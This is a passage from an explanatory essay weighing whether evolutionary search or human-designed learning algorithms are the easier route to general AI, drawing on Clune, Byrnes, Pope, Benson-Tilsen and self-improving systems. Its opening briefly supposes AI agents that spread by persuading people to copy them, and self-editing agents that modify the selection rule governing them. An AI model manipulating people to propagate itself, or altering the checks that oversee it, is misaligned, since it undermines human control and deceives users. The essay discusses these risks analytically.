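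The difference matters because a breeder can select for usefulness, while an ecosystem favours whatever leaves more copies. If people could freely copy and modify AI agents, selection would favour agents that persuaded people to copy them, whether or not they did good work. Selection favoured Tierra's parasites because they also left more copies.

Müller and colleagues think that evolvable AI may emerge soon and that debates about AI safety have underestimated the possibility. Maarten Boudry disagreed in a reply published in July 2026. *Is evolvable AI a threat?*, by prior probability, lists the reply as *Domesticated, not feral: Why evolvable AI is not yet a Darwinian threat*.

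The self-editing agents described above are domesticated in this sense. An agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine can rewrite its own code, but it cannot change the outer program that chooses parents, runs the tests and maintains the archive. *Hyperagents* reports preliminary experiments in which the system also modifies the rule for choosing parents.

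## The arguments over which route is easier

The systems in the previous section mix selection, gradient learning and human design, so supporters of each can claim their successes. People disagreed about which route is easier long before these systems existed, partly because they were measuring different things. Clune mainly counts the ideas that people still have to find, and accepts that his route needs more computing. Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, puts more weight on the computing and research time that an automated search would take. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do what people can do across many fields.)

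### Clune's three pillars

Clune wants to automate three parts of AI research, which he calls pillars:

- designing the architecture, meaning how a network's neurons are arranged and connected;
- designing the learning algorithm;
- generating the environments and data that the system learns from.

His main evidence is the trend he saw in computer vision, where learned systems replaced hand-designed ones. By 2019 automated search seemed to be replacing hand design for architectures too. It had produced record results on CIFAR and ImageNet, two image-recognition benchmarks on which people had spent years trying to improve results by hand. He expected learned learning algorithms to replace hand-designed ones as well.

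One method he describes for the second pillar uses a network whose connections stay fixed while it works on a task. The network can still learn during the task because its internal activity carries information from one moment to the next. Between tasks, an outer search adjusts the connections to make the network a better learner. This search can be slow and wasteful and still produce a fast learner, as evolution did.

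Clune considers the third pillar the hardest. Rewarding intelligence directly would not work, because every bacterium in a population would score zero on an IQ test. A reward can also encourage the wrong work. Microwave ovens came from radar research, and paying engineers to heat food faster would not have led to them. Having agents play against each other is not enough either. They can keep improving at Go, but they will never learn to drive or write poetry, because their world contains neither.

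The algorithm therefore has to generate new environments, as POET does with its obstacle courses. Clune suggests keeping an environment if agents from earlier environments learn it faster than untrained agents would, and if they still have something to learn from it. He offers this only as a starting point and says he does not know what the right reward is.

Clune believes that this route needs fewer building blocks than the manual one, which would make it easier in the sense that researchers would have fewer ideas to discover. He also says that it is the only approach known to be possible, because evolution has already produced intelligence. But evolution's success shows only that the full process works, with all the time and resources it used. Clune proposes an abstraction of that process that would need far less computation, and nobody has shown that any such abstraction works.

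His central claim is also hard to test. He allows that the manual path might need only a few simple ideas, but says that a system that learned everything from a few principles would look more like an AI-generating algorithm. If people found those principles through ordinary research, both sides could claim to have been right.

### Evolution as an inventor

Many machine learning researchers regard evolutionary algorithms as poor optimisers and see no reason to study them further. Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) reply in *Open-endedness* that evolution interests them for a different reason, namely that a single run of it produced photosynthesis, flight and the human mind without aiming at any of them. Comparisons on Atari games or text prediction do not measure this ability because they all set a goal in advance.

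They also give a reason to think the problem can be solved. The brain has trillions of connections, but the process that produced it may be much simpler to describe. If so, writing a program that generates intelligence could be easier than engineering intelligence by hand. They attribute the lack of progress partly to how few researchers have worked on the problem.

The other reason, Stanley and colleagues acknowledge, is that the solution has been hard to identify. Selection, fitness and competition explain what happened in nature, but a programmer cannot work out from them what to write. Even novelty search and MAP-Elites stop producing interesting results within days, because the problems they work on offer limited possibilities. In nature, solutions create new problems. Trees were a way of surviving, and once they existed, an animal could survive by being tall enough to eat their leaves.

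In one attempt to reproduce this effect, Jonathan Brant and Stanley evolved mazes and robots together. A robot that solved a maze could reproduce, and so could the maze. The mazes and robots both became more complex. Stanley and colleagues imagine coming back after a billion years to find mazes the size of the solar system and robots able to solve them, and they are unsure whether that would count as the open-endedness they want. Under Taylor's scheme, it would probably count as exploratory novelty.

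A short program may still be hard to find. There are about 10³⁰¹ possible 1,000-bit programs, and a researcher might have to run each one for a long time to learn whether it was open-ended.

We should compare the rules of an open-ended process with the brain's learning algorithm rather than its connections, because people who build learning systems do not specify the connections either. Byrnes notes that the human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, while the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, has more than 100 trillion synapses, the junctions between neurons. He acknowledges that the number of synapses overstates how much a brain stores, but still concludes that people learn nearly all of their knowledge during their lives. The rules and the learning algorithm may both be simple, so simplicity alone does not favour evolution.

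Hughes and colleagues argue that a superhuman system must keep producing things that are new to people and that people can learn from. A model trained once on a fixed collection of data cannot do this forever, because an observer would eventually stop finding anything new in it. They propose combining large trained models, which already capture some of what people find interesting, with processes that keep generating new problems and data.

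This conclusion depends partly on what counts as superhuman. A system that beat every expert at a long but fixed list of tasks would be superhuman in the ordinary sense, even if it eventually stopped surprising anyone. The argument also doesn't require mutation and selection. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, which learned through gradient descent, as open-ended. Stanley and colleagues allow that deep learning might produce open-endedness, so one can accept their goal without choosing evolution as the method.

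### The case for writing the learning algorithm

Byrnes argues against a particular prediction, which is that an automated search will do most of the design work and produce a general intelligence whose workings its programmers do not understand. The search could use gradient descent as well as mutation, so he is not defending gradients against evolution. He thinks that people will write the learning algorithm themselves, and he prefers a different analogy with biology:

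| In a person | In an AI system |
|---|---|
| The genome | The code that engineers write |
| Learning during a lifetime | Training |
| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained model |

On this analogy engineers take evolution's place, and training corresponds to a childhood.

He starts with the history of engineering. The Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds, and people who build machines with flapping wings study animals and aerodynamics. None of them bred generations of flying machines. People also designed the well-known learning algorithms.

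One commenter on the essay objected that machine learning is unlike aviation because it already depends on enormous automated searches. Trained models have improved a great deal, while the algorithms that train them have changed much less. Byrnes conceded that such historical comparisons have limits, but added that inventions such as the Transformer were important changes to the training algorithm.

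He next argues that automated search works best for programs that take little computing power to run, so that the search can test millions of versions, and that are too complicated for people to write. A program that recognises objects in photographs meets both conditions, because it can run thousands of times a second and has to capture a huge number of details, such as the shapes and colours of trucks. A learning algorithm meets neither, because testing it once may occupy a supercomputer for weeks and its principles are fairly simple.

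The slow tests limit how much information selection can gain. For a rough estimate, suppose each test takes a month and a project lasts ten years, which allows 120 tests if candidates are tested one at a time. If selection gains at most one bit per test, as in the theory discussed earlier, the project gains at most 120 bits, enough to specify about 15 characters of text. Testing a thousand candidates at once raises the limit to 120,000 bits, enough for a short program, but requires 120,000 month-long training runs. Real populations also gain far less than this limit.

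The searches that discovered learning rules avoided this problem by using small tasks that ran quickly. This can work if a rule that does well on small tasks also does well on large ones, as Lion did, so testing an algorithm that needs a lot of compute does not always take a lot of compute. Byrnes accepts that such searches will probably contribute to AGI, but expects them to adjust parts of algorithms that people designed. When a commenter cited a search that had rediscovered a standard rule for reinforcement learning, he replied that its designers had made sure the rule was among the options. The search had supplied one short formula within thousands of lines of code that people had written.

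### The run-time penalty

Byrnes also argues that a program that people do not understand will run slowly. Two networks with the same architecture perform almost the same low-level operations, mostly multiplying grids of numbers, whatever they have learned. If a network has to sort a list or look up a stored fact, it must do so by multiplying these grids, although the chip has much faster ways to do both. A programmer who knew that the system needed to sort a list would use an ordinary sorting routine.

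He thinks a general intelligence needs several parts that do different kinds of calculation, like those in the brain. A search that built all of them from one kind of operation might therefore produce a system that ran orders of magnitude slower than one people designed. The extra computing needed to run it would be in addition to the computing used for the search.

Byrnes and a commenter disagreed about the size of the penalty, though neither had measurements. The commenter expected it to be well under a factor of ten for nearly any useful algorithm, if people chose an architecture suited to fast hardware. Byrnes replied that he thought an older kind of network, for example, would be very inefficient at exploring possible moves several steps ahead in a game.

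Later systems get around the problem in two ways. A language model can call an ordinary program to sort or calculate instead of doing everything inside the network. AlphaEvolve searches through code instead of network parameters, and a compiler can turn that code into efficient instructions. Byrnes had noted that searching directly through low-level code would remove the penalty, but did not think it feasible. Language models have since made it practical to search through ordinary code, at least for programs that can be tested automatically.

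A network runs at the same speed whether gradients or mutations set its parameters, so the penalty is not a reason to prefer gradients to evolution.

### A learning algorithm that nobody wrote

The most serious objection to Byrnes is based on language models. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could do a new task after being given a few examples, without any change to its parameters. Gradient learning produced this ability, which nobody had programmed, while training the model to predict text. Some commenters therefore called it a learning algorithm found by automated search. It is also close to what Clune wanted from his second pillar, although no mutation was involved.

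Byrnes replied that this kind of learning is too limited for AGI. He compared it to a person using ideas they already have, such as recognising a hat shaped like a banana the first time they see one. Learning linear algebra is different because each concept depends on earlier ones, and he thinks this requires lasting changes to the synapses, or to the parameters in a network. A critic answered that a system could write what it learned to an external memory and read it back later.

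They agreed that their dispute was about whether a reasonably efficient general AI could work without changing its own parameters after training. The self-editing agents of 2025 and 2026 offer some evidence that it could. They improved while their language model stayed the same, by writing better tools and, in the case of hyperagents, adding a lasting memory. But writing better coding tools is much easier than developing a new field of mathematics, so Byrnes could still be right that the harder kind of learning requires parameter changes.

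Another commenter still thought fully learned systems were possible, but slow progress in this area had raised their estimate of the computing required from about 10²⁸ operations to about 10³³. The lower figure is about 20 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, and the higher one is about two million times. On this view, the choice between the routes depends mostly on how soon that much computing becomes affordable.

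### Lifetimes and generations

Some writers expect AI to improve suddenly, because human abilities took off in a tiny fraction of evolutionary time. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, attributes the human takeoff to a flaw in how evolution uses learning. Animals learn throughout their lives, but almost everything they learn disappears when they die. Evolution passes on only their genes, which change slightly from one generation to the next.

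He estimates this loss by assuming that a brain makes two updates per second. That is about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, during which evolution makes one. Once people had culture, they could pass on some of what they had learned. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would accumulate information about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

These units are rough because the calculation treats one update to a brain as worth at least as much as one generation of selection, although selection can act on many genes at once in a large population. Even if a brain update were worth only a thousandth as much, culture would still be about 100 times faster.

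An engineer who copied evolution's schedule would therefore waste computing by training a system for a billion steps, erasing what it had learned, changing the design slightly and starting again. Pope says the best use yet found for a computing budget is to choose the settings with small models and then train one large one. OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing.

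However, counting updates shows how fast knowledge accumulates once a suitable brain exists, and is weak evidence of how hard that brain was to produce. By the same count, a chimpanzee's brain also makes about a billion updates in 20 years, but no chimpanzee learns algebra. Pope thinks brains improved gradually and culture caused the sudden change, which would make the final biological steps less important. Even so, something had to produce a brain that could support culture, and on Earth the slow outer search did.

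AI development also has an outer search, in which researchers compare designs, keep the ones that work and publish the results. They need far fewer trials than evolution because they can reason about why a design failed and apply what they learned to the next attempt. Counting only the computing used in training runs leaves out this thinking, and so understates the effort the designed route takes.

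### Whether anyone has the missing ideas

Clune and Byrnes each hope that their preferred route needs only a manageable number of new ideas. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2023), in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, suspects that nobody yet has enough ideas for either route. He is responding partly to Carl Shulman's argument that people will eventually have enough computing power to find general intelligence by running a very large simulated evolution.

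Benson-Tilsen broadly agrees, but he expects early attempts to produce "basically nothing". Life might never get started, or the organisms might get no further than the abilities their designers built in. Researchers could add more realistic physics or search for better worlds, but both would take more computing. Shortcuts that save computing may also remove something that evolution needed, which is a particular problem for Clune because his programme depends on finding shortcuts that work.

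The experiments partly support Benson-Tilsen's argument. Self-copying programs arose from random bytes in the BFF soup, so getting started was easier than he expected, at least in a suitable language. What followed fits his prediction better. The later replicators made good use of instructions already in the language, and POET's agents only ever encountered uneven ground. Tierra's protected memory was a shortcut that limited the system by leaving its organisms relatively isolated.

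Benson-Tilsen makes a similar point about self-play, in which a program plays against itself and so has an endless supply of opponents that get harder as it improves. He thinks the self-play in evolution, and in children, contains many more ideas than that. He therefore disagrees with people who conclude that AI already has the ingredient that made evolution powerful, because one useful version of a method isn't necessarily the most powerful version.

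Clune and his critics draw different conclusions from *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Sutton argued that general methods able to use more and more computing eventually beat methods based on human knowledge of a particular task. Clune takes this as support for automating the design of AI. Byrnes points out that all of Sutton's successful examples are algorithms that people wrote, and Benson-Tilsen adds that somebody still has to invent the general methods.

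One reply to Benson-Tilsen is that training has already produced structure that its designers do not understand. For example, developers wrote a fairly simple learning algorithm, and networks learned to translate between languages through training, without anyone programming in a method. General intelligence might arise the same way, in which case people may need fewer new ideas than he thinks.

He answers that a language model's concepts are mostly "in the data". The model learns them from a very large number of examples and can combine them, but it does not adapt them to a new situation as a person would. He compares AI development with animal breeding, which succeeds even though breeders know little about how their animals' bodies work. Breeders select from animals that evolution has already refined, and he thinks AI developers have no comparable stock of minds.

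This was a judgement about the models of 2023. AlphaEvolve's matrix method was new, so it cannot have been in the training data. However, the system seems to do best at combining standard ideas, which is closer to Benson-Tilsen's view. The remaining disagreement is about how far a system can get by combining existing ideas, and much of human science also works that way.

In 2023 he gave AGI a 3% to 10% chance of arriving within 10 to 15 years and put his median arrival date at about 2075. In a later dialogue with Abram Demski, *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, he still argued that AGI was not extremely likely within ten years. He says he has almost no idea how much more understanding is needed, so these dates are much less informative than his reasons for doubting that current ideas are enough.

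### The record to late 2026

The most capable AI systems today are large networks that learned by gradient descent, first by predicting human text and other human data and then through further training, including reinforcement learning. They give a mixed result for Clune's three pillars:

| Pillar | Main source in leading language models |
|---|---|
| Architecture | People, who designed the Transformer and most of its later improvements |
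| Learning algorithm | People for the training rule; gradient learning for the ability to learn from examples in a prompt |
| Environments and data | Human writing, tasks that people set, and some material that models generate |

Clune feared that the manual path would require people to combine dozens or even hundreds of parts. The most ambitious efforts he knew of had combined about six to thirteen. Current models use several items from his list, including attention, skip connections, and normalization. People found these parts and made them work together without an automated search, so combining them has proved more manageable than he expected, though general AI could still need many more.

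This does not refute Clune's long-term prediction, because he expected the manual path to produce better systems in the near and middle term and learned designs to overtake them later. The manual path also had far more resources. Clune estimated in 2019 that tens of thousands of researchers were following it and very few were working on his alternative. But it had more resources partly because it performed better. Simulated evolution had a head start of decades, and people invested in large networks because making them larger kept improving them.

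Byrnes's argument has held up well as a description of how developers work. They write the training algorithm, test changes and try to understand the results. He was right that an automated search would not design that algorithm from scratch within the next few years. His assumption that the designers would be human now looks less certain.

AI systems already do some of this work. AlphaEvolve, which uses Gemini to propose changes, has helped speed up Gemini's training, and the agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote their own tools. In both cases, people still chose the goals and the tests.

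An AI system that designs part of its successor fits neither side of the original argument. It isn't a blind search, because it can read earlier research, explain a failure and choose the next experiment accordingly, but it isn't human design either. Clune could call it an early AI-generating algorithm, and Byrnes could call it ordinary engineering done by a new kind of engineer, particularly if the resulting code is readable. Pope allowed for something like this in 2023, when he named AI systems that do AI research as one way progress could suddenly speed up.

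Automating the designer would leave people with less design work, which was one of the three meanings of "easier", but it would not reduce the computation each test needs. An AI system doing the research would still need a full training run to find out whether a new learning algorithm works at full scale, so it would have the same reason as a human researcher to think carefully before each test.

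### What learning borrows from human data

Human writing is a product of biological evolution, which produced the writers' brains, and cultural evolution, through which people accumulated knowledge over many generations. A model trained on this writing can use the results without repeating either process. Pope describes culture as a way of giving each generation better training data, and language models also use it as training data.

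For his own programme, Clune suggested giving the environment generator access to the internet so that it could create tasks from textbooks, videos and existing benchmarks. OMNI-EPIC later did something similar by having language models write tasks for simulated agents. Human writing is also AI developers' closest equivalent to the breeder's stock of animals, because it contains ideas that people have already tested and improved.

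Systems that learn without human data show how much that data contributes. Programs have reached superhuman strength at Go by playing only against themselves, and AdA learned to experiment with unfamiliar objects in generated worlds. None of these systems can discuss history or repair software, because nothing in their worlds involves either. Models trained on human writing can do both. Their wider range of abilities therefore seems to come largely from the data, although these models also used larger networks and more computing power.

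Writing records the results of thought much better than the process. It contains proofs, arguments and working programs, but not the brain activity that produced them or the rule by which the writer's brain learned. A model trained on text therefore acquires many human concepts and methods without copying the human learning algorithm. This may be one reason language models need far more text than a person reads in a lifetime.

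Human data also distorts the comparison between evolution and learning. A simulation like Tierra starts with one short program, while a language model starts with a large part of what people have written. The gap between their abilities therefore reflects the data as well as the difference between mutation and gradients. The EGGROLL experiment is more informative because evolution strategies and gradient training learned from equal amounts of text. Evolution strategies still needed far more computation. Text suits gradient learning particularly well, because every character gives the network an error to correct.

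Evolutionary search can also use human knowledge. AlphaEvolve does so through its language model, and fine-tuning with evolution strategies does so by starting from a trained network. In both cases, gradient learning has already extracted that knowledge from the data.

Borrowing is less useful where people have left no record. Pope expects AI systems to struggle to extend their abilities to a new field without collecting data from it, just as scientists need experiments. A system that collects its own data has to decide which experiments are worth doing in a field nobody has described. Stanley and colleagues want to solve a similar problem, and more existing text would not be enough to solve it.

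The success of systems trained on human data is also weak evidence of how hard it is to produce intelligence in a world that has none. Clune wanted to know which simple conditions allow intelligence to arise, and thought the question worth pursuing even if another route reached general AI first. Building a language model doesn't answer that question, because the model learns from data produced by humans, who had already evolved intelligence.
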